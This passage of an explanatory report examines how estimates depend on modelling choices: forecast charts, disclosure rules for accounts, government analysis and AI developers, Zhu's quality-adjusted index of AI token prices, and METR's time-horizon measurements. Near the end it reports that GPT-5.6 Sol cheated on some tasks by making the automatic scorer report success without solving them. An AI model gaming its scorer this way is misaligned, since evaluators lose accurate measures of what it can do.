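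A graph of a single range can mislead in the same way. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, asked 440 Americans to identify the pattern in a set of temperature forecasts. Some saw each forecast as a line, and others saw a shaded band around the median. People who saw a band with an inner and an outer interval were more likely to think the forecasts gathered around one central peak, even when there were two clusters. Those who saw all 22 lines generally identified the pattern more accurately, though the answer options were also drawn with lines, which may have helped them. The advantage over a band was less clear for people who saw only nine lines, especially when there were two clusters.

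In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) measured trust in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, in three studies with 1,299 participants according to Northeastern University. Zou and colleagues, who did not measure trust themselves, cite that work as evidence that about nine forecasts may be a good compromise between trust and ease of interpretation. The analysts have ten burglary models, so they can draw them all.

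They should be more careful with a chart of only models A and B. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues found that some readers relied on accidental features such as the points where lines crossed. The council could check for such misreadings by showing its headline and chart to a few dozen residents and asking whether burglary is rising. If many answer yes or no, the analysts should rewrite the headline or redraw the chart.

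## What are forecasters required to disclose?

Disclosure rules cover particular kinds of estimate, such as the figures in company accounts, not forecasts in general. A researcher who posts a forecast of AI progress on a website can usually report only one of several models without breaking any disclosure rule.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. Some are law, and a regulator can punish a company that ignores them. Others are instructions that a government gives its own analysts, which outsiders can rarely enforce. Reporting standards for scientists are voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them.

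### Company accounts

Companies have to estimate many of the amounts in their accounts, such as what they will lose in a lawsuit or pay in pensions. The main international rules on disclosing this uncertainty are paragraphs 125 to 133 of the standard IAS 1. A new standard, IFRS 18, replaces IAS 1 for financial years that begin in 2027 or later. The IFRS Foundation's *Tabella di confronto dei requisiti dello IAS 1 e dell'IFRS 18* (2024) shows that these paragraphs move to a different standard, IAS 8, as paragraphs 31A to 31I.

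The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* sets out the central duty: "An entity shall disclose information about the assumptions it makes about the future". The duty also covers other major sources of uncertainty, but it applies only if there is a significant risk of a material change to an asset or liability within the next financial year. A company that expects to clean up a mine in 2050 might therefore not have to disclose its assumptions about the cost, however uncertain, if the estimate is unlikely to change within the next year.

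Companies must describe each uncertainty and give the amount in the accounts that it affects, but they do not always have to show how much that amount could change. The IASB lists sensitivity to methods and assumptions only as an example of what a company might provide. If working out the possible effects is impracticable, the company can instead state that a different outcome could require a material change.

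Under the stricter rule for pensions, companies must publish a sensitivity analysis for each significant assumption. These assumptions typically include the discount rate, which is the interest rate used to convert future payments into today's money. For a single payment of $100 million due in 20 years, the liability is about $38 million at a rate of 5% and about $46 million at 4%.

Companies base this rate on "high quality" corporate bonds, but the pension standard does not specify which bonds qualify. Companies had usually counted bonds with one of the two highest credit ratings. After the financial crisis fewer bonds had those ratings, and the committee that interprets the standards was asked whether lower-rated ones could count. Such bonds generally pay more interest, so including them would raise the rate and make the liability look smaller. The committee declined to issue more guidance,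 but noted that companies must disclose significant judgements of this kind. A reader who disagrees with a company's choice of bonds can use the sensitivity analysis to estimate the liability at another rate.

The American rule comes closer to requiring the result of another model. The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires companies that report to it to explain why each critical accounting estimate is uncertain (*Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information*, 2021). According to PLI's *The New MD&A Rule*, they should also disclose "the sensitivity of the reported amount to the methods, assumptions and estimates" behind it, and how much the estimate or its assumptions have changed.

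Those last two duties apply only if the information is material and "reasonably available". Suppose a company values its offices from recent sales of similar buildings. Valuing them from their rent might give a much lower figure, but if the company has never done that calculation, it could argue that the result isn't reasonably available.

International accounting rules require a company to disclose the nature and amount of a change in an estimate, including one caused by a new measurement technique. If the company finds a mistake, it must correct the earlier figures and explain the error. Forecasters could usefully make the same distinction. If a forecast of 1,040 burglaries becomes 970, the council needs to know whether the analysts received new data, changed the model or found a mistake in a spreadsheet.

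### Government analysis

British government analysts follow the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which replaced the 2015 edition. The guide uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and analysts who don't follow a recommendation must explain why. It calls the person who reviews an analysis the assurer, and its firmest rule is that "the assurer and the analyst shall be independent."

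The guidance on alternatives is weaker. Analysts should keep a log that quantifies the effect of each assumption, and should record which methods they considered. The guidance lists details of any sensitivity analysis only among the documents that analysts may supply.

If the analysts logged the steady trend in the burglary forecast as an assumption, they would have to quantify its effect or explain why they had not. If they treated it as a choice of method, they could write that they had considered a trend that bends and leave out its result of −3%.

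American agencies use Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to estimate the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. OMB issued a new edition in November 2023, but *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 edition.

Under the 2003 edition of the circular, agencies whose results depend heavily on certain assumptions should test plausible alternatives. If an alternative turns a net benefit into a net cost, they should investigate which assumption is more appropriate. The circular also requires a formal analysis of uncertainty for regulations with annual costs or benefits above $1 billion, as Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing* notes.

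For one assumption the circular names the alternatives itself. Agencies normally calculate net benefits with discount rates of both 3% and 7%. Take a regulation that costs $20 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in 30 years:

| Discount rate | Value today of the damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $41 million | +$21 million |
| 7% | $13 million | −$7 million |

An agency that wanted the regulation could not publish only the first row. This requirement works because every agency faces the same choice, so OMB can specify the alternatives in advance. Nobody could list the alternatives for every kind of forecast, but a council that commissions several crime forecasts a year could require each one to include both a projection that assumes a steady trend and one that allows the trend to change.

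### Checklists for scientists

Simon Pollett and colleagues published EPIFORGE, a voluntary 19-item checklist for epidemic forecasters, in 2021. Forecasters who follow it should describe the model and its assumptions, present the uncertainty, and state whether they made the forecast in real time or after the event. Where possible, they should also compare the model's results with those of a benchmark or another model.

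That comparison can show whether a complicated model is more accurate than a simple one, but it doesn't necessarily show how much the forecast depends on the choice between them. Two models may have been equally accurate in past epidemics and still give different forecasts for the next one.

GATHER, an 18-item checklist from 2016, covers estimates of health, such as the number of malaria deaths in a country that records few deaths. Under GATHER, researchers should explain how they evaluated the candidate models and chose the final one, and report the results of any relevant sensitivity analysis. They should also list which sources of uncertainty their intervals include and which they leave out. To follow this last item, the burglary analysts would have to state that the interval from 2% to 6% assumes model A is right.

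If the estimates update an earlier set, GATHER also calls for the reasons for any changes. It deals with model dependence more directly than the other scientific and AI standards discussed here. Its main gap is that researchers who never ran a sensitivity analysis have no results to report.

### AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making biological weapons. A company can show that it complies by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate".

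Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In it, they must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. Such a condition resembles a break-even value, although it doesn't have to be a number. For instance, if a company calls a risk acceptable because criminals could not obtain a certain material, it should state that easier access to that material would change its conclusion.

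The code does not require a second risk model or a figure for how much the estimate changes when an assumption does. Verbal estimates make this gap in the requirements harder to notice. If one defensible model gives a probability of 1% and another gives 4%, a company could call both "low".

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. A developer could keep the same framework but change the model it uses to estimate a risk, and not have to explain any resulting difference in the estimate.

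SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that ran five models and published only the lowest estimate might break this rule. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer could defend its choice by showing that the model that produced the lowest estimate was credible.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's approach. Neither state requires developers to calculate a probability or show how it depends on the choice of model, so any figure they publish is voluntary.

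STREAM, a voluntary standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers how AI developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. Developers should describe how they ran and scored each test, give margins of error, and report results under alternative test conditions. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they decided this beforehand, which would discourage them from moving the threshold after seeing the score. STREAM does not cover the step from a test score to the probability that someone causes harm, where the choice of risk model matters most.

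### The rules compared

In this table, "recommended" includes anything that forms part of a voluntary standard.

| Regime | Method named | Alternatives reported | Size of sensitivity given | Changes since last version explained | Independent check required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International accounting rules | Required for some estimates | No | Required for pensions, otherwise an example | Required | Not by these rules, but audit laws often do |
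| US SEC rule | Not separately | No | Expected if material and available | Expected if material and available | No full audit of this part |
| UK AQuA Book | Recommended | Methods considered, but not their results | Recommended for logged assumptions | Recommended for changes of plan | Required |
| US Circular A-4 (2003) | Expected | Expected for important assumptions | Expected | No specific rule | OMB reviews major regulations |
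| EPIFORGE | Recommended | Comparison model, where possible | No | Version number only | No |
| GATHER | Recommended | How the final model was chosen | Recommended, if analysed | Recommended | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Recommended | No | No | Recommended | Recommended, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | General approach required | No | No | For the framework, not each estimate | No |
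| STREAM | Recommended | Alternative test conditions | For test scores, not risk | No | No |

### Boilerplate and hand-picked tables

A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still tell readers almost nothing. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Modernize MD&A and Other Financial Disclosures* (2020) notes that companies' discussions of estimates often duplicated their descriptions of accounting policies. The SEC responded with a rule that the discussion "must supplement, but not duplicate" the notes to the accounts. According to PLI, the SEC had already used this wording in its 2003 guidance, 17 years before making it a rule.

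The UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, found many good examples when it reviewed companies' disclosures, but still wanted companies to give sensitivities more often and more meaningfully. When the IASB consulted on its *Proposed illustrative examples*, some respondents, mainly accountants, wanted one example to be more specific instead of simply repeating the requirements. A few suggested adding numbers and a fuller illustration of the sensitivity analysis.

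A simple test of a disclosure is whether it could appear unchanged in someone else's forecast. "Our estimate depends on assumptions about the trend" fails because it could appear in almost any forecast. A more specific disclosure would be "Allowing the trend to bend changes our estimate from +4% to −3%."

Numbers can mislead too, if the author chooses which ones to show. The burglary analysts could publish a robustness table showing that the estimate falls only from 4.0% to 3.6% when they include attempted break-ins. The table would be accurate, but it would make model A look solid by testing a choice that has little effect on the estimate. A better rule would require analysts to report the defensible change that moved the estimate most, or to let someone else choose the tests.

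An outside reviewer can also ask for missing results. Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB, covers both the disclosures that accompany an estimate and signs that managers may have biased it. American auditors check the financial statements but do not audit the managers' discussion, which contains the sensitivity information that the SEC asks for. Government reviewers may not be fully independent. OMB, for example, is separate from the agencies whose regulations it reviews but works for the same president.

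Rules also need enforcement. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a commentary on Circular A-4, argues that barriers to implementing best practice remain a major concern, whatever the guidance contains. California's law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. It can fine a company for not publishing its risk assessment, but not for using only one risk model, because the law doesn't require a second.

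### Fixing the plan in advance

*Pre-specification* means fixing choices before seeing the results, and it can cover the headline as well as the list of models. The burglary analysts could decide in advance that if the models disagree about the sign, they will state in the first sentence that the direction is unknown. If they publish the plan, anyone can compare the report with it.

Plans sometimes have to change for good reasons. Suppose that model A was to use twenty years of data and leave out attempted break-ins, but the police stop recording attempts separately. The analysts then have to include them. A public log of deviations would record the date, the reason, whether they had already seen the new results, and the estimate before and after the change:

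| Change to the plan | Reason | Results already seen? | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include attempted break-ins | Police stopped recording them separately | No | +4.0% | +3.6% |
| Use four years of data instead of twenty | Older years now seem less relevant | Yes | +4.0% | −2.1% |

Each row uses model A and makes one change to the original plan. The first change was unavoidable and had little effect. The second might also be justified, because burglary may really have started to fall. But the analysts made it after seeing the results, and it reversed the conclusion, so the council should ask for independent evidence of the fall. If the analysts could no longer calculate the original estimate, they should record that too.

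A plan is much less useful without a log, because few readers will compare the finished report with the original plan. In a 2021 paper, Aline Claesen and colleagues made that comparison for 27 psychology studies that had each received a preregistration badge from the journal that published them. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every change and nine disclosed none.

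The log also has to be public and keep its old entries. Under the AQuA Book, the person who commissions an analysis should sign off the design, and analysts should document later changes. This helps reviewers inside government, but an outsider can't tell whether an unpublished plan was written before the results. Forecasters who update their work should therefore keep earlier versions online, including any results they later withdrew, so that readers can see which change to the model changed the forecast.

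## How fast is the price of AI falling, and how much of the answer is method?

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a chunk of text such as a short word or part of a word. Analysts agree that buyers get more for their money than they did two years ago, but estimates of the yearly fall in price range from about 7% to more than 90%, largely because analysts treat improvements in quality differently, as in the example of the laptop whose price stayed at $1,000.

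*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculated several of these estimates from one dataset of 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models. The first version appeared at the end of August 2026. A revision dated November 2026 lowered the main estimate and withdrew another result.

### Following a model or following its quality

A *matched-model index* tracks each product's price while it is on sale and averages the changes. Statistical agencies normally use this method for software. It works well if products stay the same, but it misses improvements that arrive in new products.

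Suppose an AI company sells a small model for $1 per million tokens and a large one for $4. A year later it replaces both with better models at the same prices. The company never changed any model's price, so the matched-model index shows no fall, although customers now get a better model for $1.

A *hedonic index* is meant to measure the price of a fixed level of quality. The analyst first estimates how much more buyers pay for better models on sale at the same time. Suppose last year's small model cost $1 and scored 0 on a quality scale, while the large one cost $4 and scored 2. Each extra point then doubles the price. If the new small model scores 1 and costs $1, a model that good would have cost $2 last year, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 50%.

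Zhu does this for all the models at once with a regression:

*log(price) = α + β × quality + month effect + error*

Here β is the premium for quality, and the month effects measure how the price changes when quality stays constant. The premium changes over time, so Zhu fits the equation to overlapping 13-month periods, takes the latest monthly change from each, and chains these changes together.

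The quality scores come from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combined 4,605 results from 64 of them:

*logit(benchmark score) = a × (quality − d) + error*

The logit spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore gets a higher quality score than one that does equally well on easy benchmarks.

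Zhu reports yearly changes in logarithms, where a fall of x is a percentage fall of 1 − e⁻ˣ. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year, or 7%. The main hedonic index, which Zhu had specified in advance, fell by 0.51 a year, or 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). Over those eighteen months, a price of $100 would have fallen to about $90 on the first index and $47 on the second.

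### How much does the fall depend on valuing quality?

The hedonic estimate divides exactly into two parts:

*change in quality-adjusted price = change in average advertised price − β × change in average quality*

In Zhu's data, the change in the average advertised price is +0.07 a year and the adjustment for better quality is −0.58, which together give −0.51. The average price rose because the mix of models on sale shifted towards more expensive ones, even though individual models became slightly cheaper. The whole estimated fall therefore comes from the index's adjustment for quality.

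Some readers will doubt that benchmark gains are worth that much to buyers. The break-even value, at which the fall in price disappears, is about 12% of Zhu's estimate of what quality is worth (0.07 ÷ 0.58). If the gains are worth half as much as estimated, the price still changes by 0.07 − 0.29 = −0.22 a year, a fall of about 20%.

This makes the direction of the main estimate look fairly secure, but the calculation leaves out the margins of error in both parts. At the lower end of Zhu's interval, the fall is only 0.11.

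### The six suspect benchmarks

A language model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, which would inflate its score. Zhu looked for signs of this in ten "anchor" benchmarks, which link older models to newer ones on the quality scale. Zhu planned to compare models released before each benchmark with models released after it. Seven of the ten had too few earlier models for this comparison, because benchmarks such as MMLU, a general-knowledge test, are older than nearly every model in the data.

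Zhu therefore also tested whether a benchmark works differently for models from different years, after allowing for their overall quality. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data did. Models from different years differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that models had seen the questions.

Dropping the six and recalculating every model's quality left the rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scores. But the estimated fall in price slowed from 40% to 29% a year (from 0.51 to 0.34 in natural log units).

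The two-model company shows how this can happen. Suppose that dropping some benchmarks changes the quality scores as follows:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Quality, all benchmarks | Quality, some benchmarks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old small | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| New small | $1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Old large | $4 | 2 | 2 |
| New large | $4 | 3 | 2.5 |

In both columns, the four models rank in the same order and the price doubles with each point. But the new small model is now only half a point better than the old one. Last year a model that good would have cost about $1.41, so the fall to $1 is 29% instead of 50%. A price index depends on the distances between models, which a correlation between rankings does not measure. Showing that the leaderboard hardly changes without a benchmark therefore does not show that the benchmark is safe to use in a price index.

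### Allowing for errors in the quality scores

The treatment of uncertainty in the quality scores matters even more. The scores are estimates, and a model with few benchmark results has an uncertain one. The revised version of Zhu's paper compares three methods. In the pre-specified method, Zhu draws twenty possible quality scores for each model, runs the regression with each set and combines the results. The simplest alternative treats the best estimate of each score as exact. The third method, regression calibration, replaces each score with its expected true value, which pulls uncertain scores towards an average.

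| Yearly fall in log terms (95% interval) | All benchmarks | Six dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty draws for each model (pre-specified) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Scores treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The results from regression calibration lie between 0.34 and 0.89, so across all six combinations the fall is between 29% and 59% a year. The rows probably differ because random draws add noise to the scores. Noisier scores track prices less closely, which lowers the estimated premium for quality and therefore the estimated fall.

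The published interval from 0.11 to 0.89 allows for chance in the prices and uncertainty in the quality scores under one method, but not for the choice between methods, so it is a coincidence that it appears to cover all six estimates. If the two methods in the first column get equal weight, the difference between them accounts for slightly more than half of the total variance, by the formula used for the two burglary models.

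Zhu also ran fifteen preregistered specifications, which overlap with those in the table. The hedonic index fell faster than the matched one in thirteen of them. The two exceptions use 25-month periods and show a slight rise, but they cover only January to July 2026. The 95% interval includes zero in seven of the fifteen. The results therefore best support a fall, though the finding isn't robust in the strict sense.

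### How one month changed the headline

The first version of Zhu's paper reported a yearly fall of 0.73, or 52%. The revised figure of 0.51 uses the same method, but its data stop in July 2026 instead of August. The difference implies that the index fell by roughly 32% in August alone.

The likely cause is a change in how Zhu collected the prices. Prices for all the earlier months came from archived copies of web pages, while most of the August prices came from live pages. Of the 295 listings with a price in July, only 9 also appeared in August. But when Zhu matched models by name across both sources, 203 had a price in both months, and their median change was zero.

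Zhu had set a rule for deciding whether to include August, and under that rule August should have been included. After inspecting the data, Zhu ended the main period in July anyway. A change made at that stage is normally suspect, but this one seems justified because the reason is specific, the new headline result is less dramatic than the old one, and the revised paper reports both the August result and the fact that the original rule would have kept August. Other choices of period matter less. For example, starting in February 2025 instead of January gives 0.43.

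### The price of a completed task

Buyers care more about the cost of finished work than the price of a token. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use far more tokens on each task. If a model costs $4 per million tokens and uses 10,000 on a task, the task costs 4 cents. If its successor costs $2 per million but uses 30,000, the task costs 6 cents, although the token price has halved.

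Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it uses per task and recalculated the index. In the abstract of the first version, Zhu wrote that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling. The evidence for this was weak, because the estimate was a rise of 0.47 a year with an interval that included zero (−0.45 to 1.39). Zhu therefore relied on the difference between the task and token rates, which was 0.98 with an interval from 0.02 to 1.95. That interval excluded zero under only one of three ways of calculating it. When Zhu used 13-month periods instead of 7-month ones, the task price fell faster than the token price, but this result was based on only five monthly changes.

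In the revised version, the task price rises by 36% or 120% a year, or falls by 38%, depending on the method and the period. Every interval includes zero, so Zhu withdrew the claim that the price had stopped falling. More data may settle the question. The source began publishing token use per task only in mid-2026, and Zhu has a single measurement for each model, so the index cannot show whether a model uses fewer tokens per task after its release.

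By then the claim had spread to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and papers. A one-line summary there, above the first abstract of *The Price of Intelligence*, said that reasoning models were causing buyers' prices to stagnate. It included no interval and no indication that the direction was in doubt.

### What the single headline hides

Zhu's reporting is better than most. The paper gives the matched and hedonic rates together, publishes the data and code, lists departures from the plan, and reports specifications that weaken its case. A reader can find the slight rise from the 25-month periods without rerunning the analysis.

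The weakness is the choice of 0.51 as the headline. Zhu specified the method behind it before seeing the results, which is good evidence that nobody picked it for its answer, but not that it is the best of the six. Someone who reads only the headline learns that quality-adjusted prices fell by 40% a year, but not that treating the quality scores as exact gives 59%, or that dropping the suspect benchmarks gives 29%.

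The main estimates all show prices falling, but by different amounts, so a range would have served readers better. For example, the summary could have said, "Adjusted for quality, token prices fell by 29% to 59% a year, depending on how we measure quality. Individual models' prices fell by 7%. The data do not show whether a completed task became cheaper."

### Why other estimates are so much larger

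Most other estimates track the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that this price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, had earlier found factors of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score.

In a newer Epoch study, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated that the price of AI has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they used five benchmarks and found the cheapest model able to reach each score at each date, taking into account the tokens it used. For example, on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost of answering a question at a given level of accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

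| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own price per token | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic headline | Average price per token at constant quality | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark level | 80% to 90% |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 92% |
| Stanford's AI Index 2025 | Price per token at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model | about 95% |

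PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* gives a fall in price from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. The last row shows that fall converted to a yearly rate.

Emberson and Roodman's thirteenfold fall and Zhu's 40% can both be right because they estimate different quantities. If ten equally good models each cost $10 and an eleventh, just as good, is released at $1, the cheapest price falls by 90%. An index that weights all eleven models equally falls by about 19%, and a matched-model index doesn't change. The price gap in this example is realistic, since Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence.

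The thirteenfold figure therefore describes a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper adequate model appears. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes the related objection that people buy a whole product, not a benchmark score. Zhu's index doesn't measure what buyers pay either, because it uses list prices without discounts and gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. Zhu expects that accounting for discounts and usage would show a faster fall, but has no data to test this.

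Emberson and Roodman's figure also depends on which benchmarks they used. They found that prices fell 39% to 43% a quarter for games and 50% to 52% for mathematics. They warn that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and one of their five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is among the six that Zhu flagged.

The choice of estimand also affects how AI compares with earlier technologies. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reported that AI's price has fallen faster than that of any other transformational technology in the past century. That is true in the comparison it describes, where AI becomes 13 times cheaper a year, DNA sequencing 1.84 times and computing 1.51 times. Zhu's headline figure for AI is only about 1.67 times a year, which would put it behind DNA sequencing. If Zhu had treated the quality scores as exact, the figure would be about 2.4 times, and AI would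 be ahead again.

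## How much does the measured length of tasks AI can complete depend on the statistical model?

Benchmark scores have no natural unit, which is partly why Zhu's price index depended so much on how it treated quality. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in hours of human work instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is one of the best known in AI. METR's published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. Other reasonable analyses of the same test results give between 5 and 8 hours.

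### From test results to hours

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours. If there are no such times, a researcher estimates the length. The AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

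AI systems usually pass short tasks and fail long ones. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how sharply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Setting the probability to 80% gives the other horizon that METR publishes:

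*80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)*

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, it would be 3 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from the 50% horizon and the slope, not measured separately. One of the original paper's main authors explains on METR's website that a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system gets better at the hardest tasks, because this makes the curve shallower.

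The gap between the two horizons is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that earlier system a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability. METR's author agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%. But measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, which is more than METR has in total.

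A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they pass much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because the people METR tested had little background knowledge of each task. Horizons also vary by type of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

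### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other choices mattered. These are some of the results for Opus 4.6, with "about" marking values calculated from METR's percentage changes:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
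|---|---|---|
| Published method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The same-slope version is one of eleven alternatives to the standard curve. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The standard curve's main weakness is that it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which AI systems occasionally fail. A single failure that the curve gave one chance in 1,000 counts against it as much as ten failures at even odds. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50%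 horizon.

METR demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The change could only improve the results, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

METR also tested the curves out of sample by leaving out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the missing results. Using the same slope for every system gave the best predictions, but several other curves, including the standard one, did nearly as well. The test therefore gives some support to the estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes over 11 hours 59 minutes, but is not conclusive.

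The private-task figure leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has published, because an AI system might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from a few long AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop occurred because a few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

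The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. To see how this error affects the horizon, METR added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. Such extrapolation is unreliable, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

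### Why most of the corrections lower the estimate

Random errors in task lengths do not cancel out at the top of the range. Suppose three tasks each really take 8 hours, but METR records them as 3, 8 and 24 hours. A system that can do 8-hour work passes all three and gets credit for a 24-hour task. The task recorded as 3 hours does not offset this, because the curve already predicted a pass there. In general, the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too high.

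This error and the failures on easy tasks both inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so these systems produce few failures that would show where the curve should fall. Weaker systems fail many of the existing tasks, so the choice of curve affects their 50% horizons much less.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. All the values in the table fall inside it, and METR says that estimates from reasonable modelling choices generally do. But on a logarithmic scale, the values all lie in roughly the bottom third of the interval, whose midpoint is about 18 hours. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random, which measures how much the result depends on which ones were sampled. Resampling cannot correct an error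 that usually pushes the estimate upwards, so the interval can include the right answer and still be centred too high.

The choice of analysis still accounts for a smaller share of the uncertainty here than it did for the town's burglaries. If the estimates of 11 hours 59 minutes and 7 hours 11 minutes get equal weight and equally wide intervals, the difference between them accounts for about 13% of the total variance on a logarithmic scale, compared with 92% in the burglary example. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. According to Lee, David Rein of METR has urged readers to take METR's warnings about noise literally.

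The downward pattern also depends on which choices METR tested. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), includes the people who tried a task and failed. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR's average leaves the attempt out. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would raise the 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 to roughly 10 to 11 hours and cancel most of the reduction. METR's author defends leaving the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. He also notes that using the ordinary average of human times would raise them by about 25%.

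A better headline than "12 hours" would have been "On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 12 hours, depending on the analysis, and could be much longer because the test has few long tasks."

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR gave three values for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differed because METR used different ways of scoring attempts in which the system cheated. A system cheats if, for example, it makes the automatic scorer report success without solving the problem.

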